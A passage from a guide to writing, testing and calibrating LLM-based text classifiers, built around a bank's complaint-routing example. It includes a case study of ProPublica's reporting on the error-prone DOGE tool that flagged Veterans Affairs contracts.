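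The writer of a rule first has to define each class and its exclusions. The exclusions matter about as much as what the classifier should catch, though writers tend to put most of their effort into the latter. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested prompts with and without detailed rules on 4,000 hand-labelled posts from the social network Bluesky. When models received only the names and short descriptions of the forbidden categories, they flagged far more random posts than people did. Adding detailed rules, with the exceptions to each category, roughly halved the share of posts they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

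Exceptions also create conflicts. Two of the models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, often disagreed about whether a post was rude. Gemma tended to label the post rude and cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen labeled it safe and cited the exception. OpenAI's guide advises writers to state which rule takes priority in such a conflict. It also warns against words such as "generally" and "usually", which leave the model to decide when the rule applies.

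The examples should come from both sides of the boundary. An angry message demanding compensation adds little, because the model would probably label it a complaint anyway. A polite message about a repeated mistake is more useful. Examples can work almost as well as written rules. In Majumdar and colleagues' tests, the best model scored 0.59 on random posts when it received earlier moderation decisions as examples and 0.60 when it received the written policy, but using the examples took about three times as long and cost about three times as much.

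Adding rules and examples to a prompt helps up to a point. When Palla and colleagues added facts and examples to a moderation prompt in stages, average accuracy rose, although some categories gained more than others. OpenAI's guide says that its model can handle policies of around 10,000 tokens, but that 400 to 600 worked best in early testing. Some rules in a long policy may also have no effect. When Majumdar and colleagues asked Gemma 4 to justify its decisions on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated, it never cited half of the 177 rules in the Bluesky policy. Many of those rules may not have applied to these posts, so a writer should look for cases that need a rule before deleting it.

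The prompt also has to specify what the model should do when information is missing. The simplest option is to add a label that sends the message to a person. But the prompt can't deal with text the model never receives. If the bank's software cuts long messages short, the software has to mark them or send them for review.

Then two people should label a sample without discussing it, using only the text the model will see. If one of them opens the customer's account, she may reach the right answer with information the model won't have, and nobody will notice that the model's input is missing it. Nakamura and colleagues barred their coders from discussion and outside sources so that people and models had the same instructions.

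When the two people disagree, someone with authority over the rule has to decide what it should be. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), a study from Apple, distinguishes disagreements caused by poor wording from those caused by different values. A ban on "offensive language" leaves unclear whether it covers a teacher who quotes a slur in class, and an added sentence can fix that once the organisation knows what it wants. A rule that requires "a sense of brotherhood" can't become clearer until someone chooses whose idea of brotherhood counts.

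A model can help find such cases, but it shouldn't settle them. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a procedure that uses disagreement between models to find ambiguous definitions. An expert then answers questions about real examples, and a model rewrites the definition. The model is instructed to take rules only from the expert's answers and to leave open anything the expert did not settle. Otherwise, it could fill a gap with a rule of its own, and that rule would look like company policy.

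Rewriting a vague codebook can greatly improve agreement. Nakamura and colleagues added clearer definitions, exclusions and guidance for mixed cases to the codebook for one of their tasks, which asked whether a text was about an adversary's domestic politics. Agreement among the three coders, measured by Krippendorff's α (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance), rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Agreement between several recent models and the coders reached 0.54 to 0.64.

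Some of the human improvement may be an artefact, because the coders were the paper's three authors, who had developed the new codebook and had already labelled the same texts once. The models had neither advantage, so their improvement is better evidence that the wording helped. Two small, older models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions, so a bank that improves its prompt for human readers still has to check that its model can follow the new version.

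Nakamura and colleagues recommend starting with a random sample and then reviewing texts on which several models disagree, since these are more likely to expose remaining problems. They would stop revising the instructions when further clarification no longer resolves the disagreements. Putting all the unresolved cases in one class may increase agreement, but the label then no longer quite matches what the organisation wanted to measure.

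### From a vague draft to a usable rule

Suppose the bank starts with a one-sentence rule: "Label a message as a complaint if the customer is generally unhappy with our service." Two members of the complaints team use it to label 60 old messages. A random 60 would contain only about three complaints, so half the sample comes from a search for words such as "refund", "still" and "again".

They disagree on 11 messages. In five, a customer reports a wrong charge and asks for the money back without sounding upset. Three are polite messages about a recurring problem. Two refer to an attached letter that neither person can see, and one is from a customer who is furious with a shop. The draft has a different problem in each group. It is unclear whether "our service" includes billing, "unhappy" makes the label depend on tone, and nothing covers missing attachments or other companies.

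The head of complaints decides that a message alleging a mistake counts as a complaint, whatever its tone. This will send more messages to the specialists, so the decision affects staffing as well as wording. The revised prompt might read as follows.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Label the customer message "complaint", "other" or "review". Use only the text of the message. Return the label and nothing else. |
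| Definition | A complaint is a message in which a customer says that the bank, or a company working for it, made a mistake, treated the customer badly or failed to do something it should have done. The customer need not be right, sound angry, use the word "complaint" or ask for compensation. |
| Complaint | Charges that the customer says are wrong. Delays that the customer objects to. Earlier problems that the customer says the bank has not fixed. |
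| Other | Questions about how a fee or product works. Requests to change details or block a card. Disputes with a shop or another company. |
| Review | Messages that depend on an attachment or earlier letter missing from the text. Messages that break off before their point is clear. |
| Precedence | If any part of the message meets the definition of a complaint, label it "complaint", even if the rest fits another label. |
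| Examples | "You charged me twice for one transfer. Please refund one." → complaint. "What is the $3 fee on my statement?" → other. "Third time I've asked for a new card. No rush, thanks!" → complaint. "The shop won't refund me. Can you help?" → other. "My letter explains what happened." → review. |

This is a little over 200 words, shorter than OpenAI's guide recommends, so there is some room for additions after the next round of labelling. The precedence line will probably need expanding. As written, it counts a message thanking the bank for fixing last month's mistake as a complaint, because the customer has said that the bank made a mistake. The two labellers would discover this the first time such a message appeared in their sample.

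They should use new messages for that round, since they have just fitted the rule to the old ones. Experienced policy writers leave gaps too. The sample spam policy in OpenAI's guide counts "low-value" promotional content as spam without defining low value, and its list of allowed content includes the line "This tool changes lives."

### The Veterans Affairs contracts

In 2025 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) used a prompt that had been through little of this. An executive order from President Trump in February had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The VA, which runs 170 hospitals, had about 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, joined the VA on 17 March as part of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk. By his second day he had a first version of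 a tool that labelled contracts "munchable" if the VA could consider cancelling them.

ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts and published its findings on 6 June 2025 in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts*. The tool used older OpenAI models available through the VA. It made two passes over each contract, one to extract details such as the value and one to decide whether it was munchable, and flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

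The prompt, which ProPublica printed with comments from experts, sorted contracts by their distance from patients. Level 0 was direct patient care, such as a bedside nurse, and Level 1 was necessary consultants whom the VA could not replace with its own staff. Level 2 and above covered anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care". The tool was instructed to spare Levels 0 and 1 and to flag everything from Level 2 up, along with any service that employees could easily take over.

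The prompt did not specify how to count layers or what made a consultant necessary. The model flagged several contracts for internet service at VA offices as "multiple layers removed" from care. For about a third of its flags, it gave the reason that VA staff could do the work, although it had no information about what staff were available and the VA had a hiring freeze at the time.

Both passes covered only the first 10,000 characters of each document, about 2,500 words by ProPublica's estimate. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract. The opening pages of a contract often contain little more than a summary. The prompt nonetheless included an instruction to consider whether maintenance prices looked reasonable, but nothing to compare them with.

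In one case the model marked every detail of a contract as "not found" but flagged it anyway, on the assumption that it was for administrative support. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients. The prompt said not to flag contracts for maintaining critical medical equipment, so the error came from the missing contract text. The prompt allowed the answer "N/A" only for modifications of existing contracts, which left no label for a contract whose text was missing.

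Other errors came from conflicts between instructions. The prompt exempted a long list of audits and compliance reviews but also required the model to flag "soft services", and it didn't specify which instruction took priority. The model classified many audit contracts as soft services and flagged them.

The tool also wrongly listed about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct figures were available in public databases, so the tool did not need a language model to find them. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected the values.

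He and others at DOGE revised the prompt only to make the model flag more contracts. In the terms used for the bank's test set, they were raising recall without looking at precision. A section of clarifications "based on past analysis errors" listed three kinds of contract that the model should have flagged and hadn't. Lavingia thought a colleague had probably found an earlier version not aggressive enough. ProPublica found no corrections for contracts that the model had flagged by mistake.

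Lavingia accepted that the tool made mistakes, but argued that other people would vet the list before anyone cancelled a contract. He told ProPublica that he would never recommend running his code and following its output. *DOGE Days*, his diary of the job, likewise describes a script that would put possible cancellations in a spreadsheet for review. The VA's press secretary told ProPublica that career experts, contracting officials and senior leaders reviewed each decision.

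If the reviews were thorough, the tool's mistakes mainly wasted staff time, but there is little public evidence of how thorough they were. VA employees told ProPublica that in an earlier round of cuts they sometimes had only hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited their justification to 255 characters. Those accounts predate the tool, so they do not show how staff treated its list, but they suggest that "human review" at the VA could be quite cursory.

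Only a small share of the cancelled contracts has been linked to the tool. The Department of Veterans Affairs' press release *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (2025) came out in early March, almost two weeks before Lavingia started work. In a letter of 13 June to the VA's inspector general, two members of the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee (2025) said that more than 650 contracts had been terminated between 20 January and 30 May. ProPublica identified at least two dozen cancelled contracts that were also on the tool's list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research.

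Two dozen is a minimum, because the VA had not released a complete and accurate list of its cancellations. It counts contracts that the tool flagged and the VA cancelled, some of which the VA might have cancelled without the tool. The senators asked the inspector general to establish which terminated contracts the tool had identified. Some retellings blur the difference between these contracts and the VA's total cancellations. *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*, an article from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, mentions about 600 cancellations alongside the "prominent role" of AI in choosing contracts to cut.

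A small pilot would probably have exposed most of these problems. If two contracting officers had labelled 50 contracts using only the first 10,000 characters of each, they would soon have asked what counted as a layer and where the rest of the document was. Instead, VA staff found some of the errors after the tool had run, and reporters and the experts they consulted found others more than two months later.

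### What a written rule makes easier

The ProPublica reporters could trace many of the errors because the rule was in plain English. According to GIJN, they read the prompt next to the results and looked for places where it had gone wrong. A trained classifier would have given them a file of weights and perhaps a set of labels without reasons. Lavingia had also published a version of the script online in late March, and VA contractors, who probably couldn't have learned much from a file of weights, wrote to him to ask how to keep their contracts or why they had lost them.

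People who cannot train a model can write and correct a prompt. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024), 37 people with no programming experience built personal moderation filters by labelling examples, writing rules or prompting a language model. Prompting gave the best results. However, participants had trouble refining their filters with all three methods, so getting a decent first version seems much easier than fixing its mistakes. Some participants ended up adding examples or rule-like instructions to their prompts.

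OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a faster way to fix a written rule. Policy experts label a small set of examples, the model labels the same set without seeing their answers, and the experts look at the differences. They can ask the model for its reasons, clarify the policy and try again. OpenAI says this cuts a policy cycle from months to hours, but that is the company's claim about its own product. Neumann and colleagues are right that the pace depends on how long people take to write and evaluate the new prompt. Still, a bank that discovers its rule misses polite complaints could have a corrected and rechecked version in use the next day.

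The complaints team can also see what an edit does before it affects customers. At 5,000 messages a day and Jev's price, running a new prompt over the last 30 days of mail would cost about $13. The team could then read a sample of the messages whose label had changed and decide whether it wanted those changes.

The same approach can produce better results than the system it replaces. On Majumdar and colleagues' 1,000 random Bluesky posts, the best prompted model had an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's moderation, which combines automated labels with human moderators. People had judged that only about 27 of those posts broke the rules, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the model found about two-thirds of them, while Bluesky's system missed nearly all.

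People can read a rule and still not know how a model applies it. Anyone who had read the VA prompt without seeing its results would have concluded that audit contracts were safe.

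## Testing before release

The bank no longer needs labels to release a classifier, so it can easily skip the test. Many social scientists, who took up prompting early, skipped theirs. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, reviewed 93 papers on labelling text with language models. Of the 85 that recommended the practice, 48 ignored validation.

Most people try a prompt on a few messages before they use it, fix what goes wrong and run it again. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) calls this "manual overfitting", because the writer fits the prompt to a handful of visible inputs and has no others to check it on. A bank that adjusts its prompt on 50 messages this way may get all 50 right without knowing how the prompt will do on the next 5,000.

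### Building the test set

The bank should draw messages at random from several weeks of real mail, so that easy, odd and rare messages appear in their natural proportions. It can't reuse the 60 messages the complaints team used to revise its rule.

People then label the sample under the written rule, without seeing the model's answers. Showing them those answers can inflate the model's score, even if checking labels looks faster than assigning them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 crowdworkers. In the main experiment, five people assigned themes to each of 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about the pandemic. Some of them saw GPT-4's suggested labels and others worked unaided. The same GPT-4 answers had an average F1 of 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

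The suggestions also changed the results. Unaided workers applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, while workers who saw suggestions applied it to 19. The themes were ambiguous and the workers were not experts, so the bank's complaints team might be harder to sway. But the suggestions didn't save any time, so the bank has little reason to risk using them.

Next, the bank splits the labelled messages into a development part, which the team can study while it revises the prompt, and a sealed part, which nobody looks at until the prompt is finished. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), which used a model to extract facts from research papers, did this on a small scale. The researchers refined their prompts on 26 papers, tested them on 125 others, and reported the model's answers only for questions on which it was more than 75% accurate.

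Several experiments show that scores on development examples can be an unreliable guide to scores on new ones. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 runs of automatic prompt revision raised accuracy by an average of 7.9 points on the examples used for tuning, but by only 5.2 points on new ones. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports two prompts that each got 16 of 24 development examples right but differed by more than 8 points on 120 held-out examples. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of checking AI-written clinical notes, gains of five to seven points on 20 consultations disappeared on 47 others.

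Adding a rule for every observed mistake can make a prompt transfer less well to new data. In one task in *SAGE* (2026), an automatic method kept adding rules to tell similar cases apart until the prompt reached about 12,000 tokens, and that prompt transferred poorly to test data.

The bank should also count its prompt revisions, because the best score among many versions is partly luck. Suppose the team writes ten versions that are all truly 85% accurate and scores each on 100 development messages. If their errors were independent, the best version would score about 90% by chance. Versions of one prompt share many errors, so the real effect is smaller, but it grows as the team tries more versions.

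The team then runs the chosen prompt once on the sealed part. If the result is poor and the team revises the prompt, those messages become development data, and the next version needs a fresh sealed sample.

### How many labels recall requires

Suppose the bank also wants to find messages from customers who can no longer pay their debts, and that these make up 2% of its mail. A random sample of 1,000 messages contains about 20 of them. If the classifier finds 18, its measured recall is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 70% to 97%, so the classifier could be missing anywhere from about 3% to 30% of these messages.

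The number of true cases in the sample determines this interval, and the other 980 messages hardly affect it. For a recall of R and a margin of error of d, the number of true cases required is roughly

n = 1.96² × R × (1 − R) / d²

With R = 0.9 and d = 0.03, n is 384. At 2% prevalence, the bank would have to label about 19,200 random messages to find that many, which would cost $9,600 at 50 cents per label. For complaints, at 5% prevalence, it would have to label about 7,700. Halving the margin d quadruples the number of labels needed.

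Precision is much easier to measure, because the bank only has to label messages the classifier has flagged. If about 75% of the flags are correct, labeling 288 flagged messages gives a margin of error of 5 percentage points. The bank can therefore easily end up with a good estimate of false alarms and almost no information about missed cases.

The cost of measuring recall also matters to regulators. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, point out that the law doesn't define "accuracy", so a platform could pick whichever measure makes it look best. They argue for reporting precision and recall, and for using stratified sampling to keep down the cost of measuring recall.

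### Sampling more of the likely cases

Stratified sampling divides the messages into groups and draws a random sample from each. The bank can form the groups from the probabilities its first prompt returns, then label a larger share of the messages in groups where true cases are likely. To correct for the uneven sampling, it multiplies each group's counts by the number of messages that each labelled message in that group represents. In the invented figures below, the bank labels 1,000 of 100,000 messages.

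| Stated probability | Messages | Labelled | True cases found | Weight | Estimated true cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 2,400 | 200 | 150 | 12 | 1,800 |
| 0.05 to 0.5 | 7,600 | 400 | 10 | 19 | 190 |
| below 0.05 | 90,000 | 400 | 0 | 225 | 0 |
| All messages | 100,000 | 1,000 | 160 | | 1,990 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier finds an estimated 1,800 of 1,990 true cases, a recall of 90%. Without the weights, the bank would have calculated 150/160, or 94%, because the sample contains too few of the messages where misses occur. The weights depend only on how the bank drew the sample, so the bank can reuse the labels and weights to test a different prompt or model.

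Gray, Lattimore and colleagues used this method at the Reserve Bank of Australia (*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons*, 2025). The bank's staff interview companies and write up the meetings, and a small language model assigns topics to each paragraph without training for those topics. Only about 7% of paragraphs get a high score for wages. In a simulation with 600 labels, the recall estimate typically missed the true value by 3.4 points with random sampling and by 1.4 points with stratified sampling. (The paper calls these figures variances, but they are the size of standard errors.) A random sample would have needed about six times as many labels to match the stratified estimate. For precision, the typical error fell only from 4.5 points to 3.6.

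Their real test used 600 paragraphs labelled by the consensus of three experts. On wages and labour, the language model had a precision of 0.96 but a recall of only 0.73. A simple word list had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.97, so it was the better tool for anyone worried about missing relevant paragraphs. Finding this difference in recall required the expert labels. A spot check of flagged paragraphs would have favoured the language model, because it would have measured only precision.

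The saving depends on the lowest group containing almost no true cases. In the bank's table, one true case among the 400 labelled messages in that group would count as 225, and estimated recall would fall from 90% to 81%. Even if a sample of n items contains no true cases, the real share in the group could be as high as about 3/n. Here that is 0.75%, or about 670 missed customers, which would reduce recall to 68%.

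*Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) gives a formula that shows why. The variance of a stratified estimate of accuracy is the sum of W² × V over the groups, where W is a group's share of all messages and V is the variance of the estimate within it. The low group holds 90% of the mail, so even a little uncertainty there has a large effect. *Agile Modeling* (2023), a study of image classifiers, left out the weights to avoid very large values, but its scores then described an artificial mix of images.

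The bank would do better to keep the weights and label more of the low group. If it labelled 1,000 messages in the middle group and 3,000 in the low group, and still found no true cases in the latter, the lower limit for recall would be roughly 85%. That takes 4,200 labels in total, compared with 19,200 for a similar lower limit from random sampling.

### Labels from another model

The bank could avoid most of this expense by having a stronger model label the test set. But the test would then measure how often the two models agree, and it would miss any mistakes they both make.

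Different language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a multiple-choice test, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Tang and Zheng cite a study of models as graders in which other language models judged 84 of Jev's most confident errors and repeated Jev's answer in 96% of their verdicts.

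A classifier looks better than it is when the model that labels its test set makes the same mistakes. On the bank's original test set, the classifier found 400 of 500 complaints. Suppose a second model finds those 400 and only 20 of the 100 that the classifier missed. If the bank treats the second model's 420 complaints as the truth, it will calculate the classifier's recall as 95% instead of 80%, because it no longer counts the 80 complaints that both models missed.

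Something similar happened in the New York experiment, where Llama 3.1's labels had an F1 of 0.44 against unaided people's labels but 0.62 against GPT-4's. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reports the same kind of bias in grammar tests, which become easier for models when a model rather than a person checks the test items.

Vendors' figures can have this weakness too. According to Tang and Zheng, TypeSafe compares Jev with the average answer of two leading models and publishes no results on public benchmarks. The comparison shows how closely Jev matches those models, which is useful to a buyer replacing one of them, but the buyer learns little about errors the models share.

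A second model is still useful for deciding which messages people should label. The bank could put the messages on which the two models disagree in a separate group and sample that group heavily. It would still have to sample the messages on which they agree.

### Results by language and group

A system can score well overall and still do poorly for some customers. Elsafty, Deußer and colleagues (2026) show this in *Evaluating Jev on Arabic* with texts that exist in both Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, and a dialect. They ran 67 systems on 43 tasks, zero-shot and with English instructions. Jev 1.14.0 came sixth overall with a mean score of 69.2, behind Gemma 4 31B with 71.8.

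One task was to identify what a bank customer wanted. The table shows accuracy on 3,073 requests that each had a standard and a Palestinian version.

| Model | Standard Arabic | Palestinian dialect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14.0 | 74.9% | 66.9% | −7.9 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 75.9% | 71.5% | −4.4 points |
| Jais 2 8B | 20.4% | 16.6% | −3.8 points |

A bank that tested only in standard Arabic would see a one-point difference between Jev and Gemma and might choose Jev for its speed or price. Its Palestinian customers would then get a classifier almost five points less accurate than Gemma. Jais, a model built for Arabic, has the smallest drop in accuracy but is too inaccurate for this task, so the bank has to look at each group's accuracy as well as the gap between groups.

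Averaging over dialects also hides differences. On a reading test, Jev lost 2.8 points in Egyptian Arabic and 8.6 in Mesopotamian Arabic. On a topic-classification task, its average loss was 0.35 points, which could be due to chance. A bank therefore can't apply the penalty measured on one task to another.

Elsafty and colleagues caution that the dialect versions vary in translation quality and wording, and that parallel versions differ from messages people write spontaneously. A bank therefore can't use their results to predict its own penalty and has to measure it on its own mail.

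A random sample makes this hard when a group is small. If a tenth of the messages were in Palestinian dialect, the bank's overall accuracy with Jev would be 74.1%, less than a point below the figure for standard Arabic. The bank would need about 500 labelled messages from each group to have a good chance of detecting the eight-point gap in unmatched messages. It can sample each language separately to get them, then reweight the results to calculate overall accuracy. Measuring recall for a rare class within each group would take far more messages.

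### When the labels feed a statistic

The bank may also use its classifier to compare groups, such as whether customers complain more in the app than by letter. Suppose complaints make up 5% of both kinds of message, but the classifier finds 90% of those in the app and 60% of those in letters. Ignoring false alarms, the bank would count 4.5% in the app and 3.0% in letters. With 10,000 messages of each kind, a standard test would find this difference statistically significant, and classifying more messages would make the bank more confident in it even though the true rates are equal.

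Baumann and colleagues measured how often labels from models and labels from humans lead to different conclusions in social science. They ran 18 models on 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, including detecting humour, stance and political ideology, with five to seven prompts per task. This produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses with both the model labels and the human labels. Each hypothesis compared two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

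LLM hacking is when the choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion, whether or not anyone intends it. In one study, it was easy to do deliberately. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. Where there was a real difference, some combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. With only the seven best models, someone could still produce a false difference in 69.7% of cases and hide a real one in 68.1%.

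Honest researchers also faced a considerable risk of reaching wrong conclusions. When they used GPT-4o, they found a difference in 26.3% of the cases where there was none, although the significance level is supposed to keep that figure at about 5%. They missed 31.7% of the real differences and got the direction of 4.3% wrong. The overall error rate was 31%, giving equal weight to cases with and without a real difference. With the smallest models, it was about 50%. Higher accuracy reduced the risk, but on one task a model with an F1 of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion for half the hypotheses.

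Baumann and colleagues also looked for what predicts these errors. All their predictors together explained only 15.4% of the variance. Of that explained variance, 56.6% came from whether there was a real difference to find, 20.8% from the task, and 7.7% from the F1 score. Using worked examples in the prompt accounted for 0.1%, and writing detailed instead of brief instructions for 0.01%.

Wording can still matter, because these figures only compare broad types of prompt at the same accuracy. Baumann and colleagues note that a better prompt may work by raising accuracy. A particular paraphrase could also reverse a finding, which is partly why deliberate hacking was so easy. But no general style of prompt offered much protection. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers choose models and prompts in advance and report every combination they try, much as the bank should count its revisions.

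The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer such errors. However, the gains were already shrinking as models grew. Llama's error rate fell only from 36.6% with 8 billion parameters to 31.6% with 70 billion.

Human labels alone did surprisingly well. With 100 of them, false differences appeared in about 10% of cases, compared with 30% to 38% for uncorrected model labels. With 1,000, the overall error rate was about 20%, lower on average than for any method that used a model. A small random sample of correct labels gives an imprecise but unbiased estimate. The comparison favours human labels, though, because the study dropped texts on which annotators disagreed and treated the remaining human labels as error-free.

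### Correcting a total

The bank doesn't have to choose between 1,000 human labels and 150,000 model labels. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, uses the human labels to estimate the model's bias and then removes it:

corrected share = model's share among all messages + mean of (human label − model label) in the human-labelled sample

Each label is 1 for a complaint and 0 for anything else. Suppose the classifier flags 6.2% of a month's 150,000 messages. People label a random 1,000 of them and find 50 complaints. The classifier flagged 60 messages in that sample, of which 40 are complaints, so it raised 20 false alarms and missed 10 complaints. The mean difference, human labels minus classifier labels, is (10 − 20)/1,000, or −1 percentage point. Adding this to 6.2% gives a corrected share of 5.2%.

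*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased for samples of any size. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the bias cancels because the model's average in the labelled sample and its average over all messages estimate the same quantity. This requires a random sample. If staff labelled only the messages that looked odd to them, the correction would be wrong.

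The corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 1.1 points. The 1,000 human labels alone would give an estimate of 5.0% with a margin of 1.4 points, and it would take about 1,600 human labels to match the corrected estimate's precision. The classifier's 150,000 labels are therefore useful, but they add only as much precision as about 600 more human labels would.

A worse classifier can make the estimate less precise. If the classifier were wrong on 6% of the messages instead of 3%, the margin would be about 1.5 points, and the bank would do better to ignore the classifier. A later version of the method weights the model's labels, and the weight can drop to zero when they don't improve the estimate.

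Baumann and colleagues tested two related corrections, which also adjust for the model's errors. These reduced false differences to or near the intended rate, but raised the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points compared with simply mixing human and model labels. The researchers conclude that 1,000 human labels alone work better on average. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives a more favorable view, citing work from 2025 in which adding model labels to a human sample gave more precise estimates than the sample alone, especially when the model was reliable. The two results are compatible because the benefit depends on how often the model is wrong. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), keeping the model's probabilities instead of only its top label can make the estimate more precise.

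*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation* suggests having experts label 5% to 10% of the texts. For the bank's monthly mail, that would mean at least 7,500 labels. The margin of error depends on the number of labels, not their share of the mail, so the bank can decide what margin it needs and calculate the number of labels from that.

The correction applies only to the total. The bank will know roughly how many complaints it received, but the ones its classifier missed will still be in the ordinary queue.

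### How early studies tested decision models

Tang and Zheng's audit of the first 28 papers on decision models suggests that published evaluations do not spare buyers any of this work. They read each paper in full and recorded its comparisons, statistics and treatment of uncertainty, using AI tools to help extract the data. A second check of the figures against the papers led to two factual corrections. Of the 28 papers, 22 evaluated Jev, five built or tested other decision models, and one was the survey of public GitHub projects.

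Several papers reported that Jev matched stronger models, but often on tests that nearly every strong model passes. In one, Jev and the other models all got 63 of 63 contract checks right. A perfect score on 63 items is compatible with an error rate of almost 5%, so the models' error rates could differ by that much. In another, Jev got 100 out of 100, but the test was 20 scientific choices repeated five times. A perfect score on 20 different questions is compatible with an error rate of 14%.

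The models' scores differed more on harder tests. Jev scored 5.8 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro on a contract-reading benchmark, and 14.6 and 19.8 points below GPT-6 Astra on two tests of judging other models' answers.

Tang and Zheng turned the weaknesses they found into a 14-item checklist and scored the papers on nine of the items. The table leaves out papers to which an item did not apply or whose text was unclear.

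| What the paper should include | Papers that did |
|---|---|
| A comparison with label probabilities from an ordinary language model | 5 of 26 |
| A comparison with a cheap text-writing model, if doubtful cases go to another model | 1 of 5 |
| A comparison with a model trained for the task, if there are enough labels | 7 of 13 |
| A check of individual decisions when requests are repeated, reordered or reworded | 17 of 26 |
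| A test with swapped or neutral option names | 1 of 27 |
| Confidence intervals or significance tests for the main results | 15 of 27 |
| A measurement of calibration, if the probabilities matter | 13 of 17 |
| Confidence thresholds set without using the test data | 7 of 7 |
| Response times with and without caching (reusing stored answers) | 3 of 20 |

The other five items are how far models' scores differ on the test, where the data came from, the exact model version and date, any choices made after seeing test results, and accuracy among the most confident answers. Tang and Zheng didn't score these because they couldn't judge them reliably from the text.

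The missing comparisons with trained models matter most to a buyer. Nearly half of the papers that could have included a trained model did not, so their readers can't tell whether one trained on a few thousand labelled examples would have done better. Models can also get the same overall score while making different decisions on individual items, as they did in one study of legal documents.

In at least seven papers, researchers changed a design, measure or threshold after seeing results. In one paper on video quality, they redesigned the inputs several times, and the main correlation score rose from 0.576 to 0.797. At least seven papers relied partly on synthetic data, including one in which an AI agent wrote both the texts and the correct labels.

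Later work may be more careful than these first papers. Tang and Zheng also caution that these problems are not unique to research on decision models. They had no comparison group, so their counts can't show whether this field is worse than others.

Most of the missing comparisons are cheap for an organisation that already has human labels. At Jev's price, running another model over the bank's 10,000 test messages would cost 84 cents.

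## Confidence scores and human review

A test set shows how often the bank's classifier is wrong, but not which future decisions will be wrong. To judge individual decisions, the bank has to rely on the probability that comes with each one. It can let the classifier act alone when that probability is high and send the other messages to people for review.

This would work well on the bank's original test set of 10,000 messages. Suppose the bank sets thresholds at 0.1 and 0.8. Messages above 0.8 go to the complaints team, messages below 0.1 go to the ordinary queue, and people read the 700 in between. If the reviewers make no mistakes, the complaints team gets 510 messages, 480 of them complaints. Precision is 94% and recall is 96%, compared with 67% and 80% for a single threshold at 0.5 and no reviewers. People would read 7% of the mail, or 350 messages a day.

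The scheme fails if the classifier is often wrong when its confidence is high. Iqbal and colleagues found that, on hate speech, Jev gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to 45.5% of the texts, but only 67.4% of those answers were correct. An organisation that accepted those answers without review would expect at most one error in ten but get about one in three.

Wrong answers should tend to have lower confidence scores than right ones, or reviewers will read the wrong messages. A common measure of this is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is no better than guessing). The scores should also be calibrated, or the bank can't tell from them how many errors it is letting through.

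### Measuring calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises calibration in one number. To calculate it, the bank sorts its test messages into bins by stated probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the actual share of complaints, and averages the gaps. Each gap counts in proportion to the number of messages in its bin:

ECE = Σ (messages in bin / all messages) × |actual share − stated probability|

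The table applies this to the bank's test set, taking 0.005 as the average probability in the lowest bin.

| Stated probability | Messages | Actual share | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 0.433 | 0.167 | 0.0050 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 9,000 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.0025 |
| All messages | 10,000 | | | 0.0075 |

The overall ECE is under one percentage point because most of the messages are easy, even though one bin is off by 17 points. Among the 700 messages that people would review, the ECE is about 7 points. The bank should therefore also calculate it for the range in which it plans to set its thresholds.

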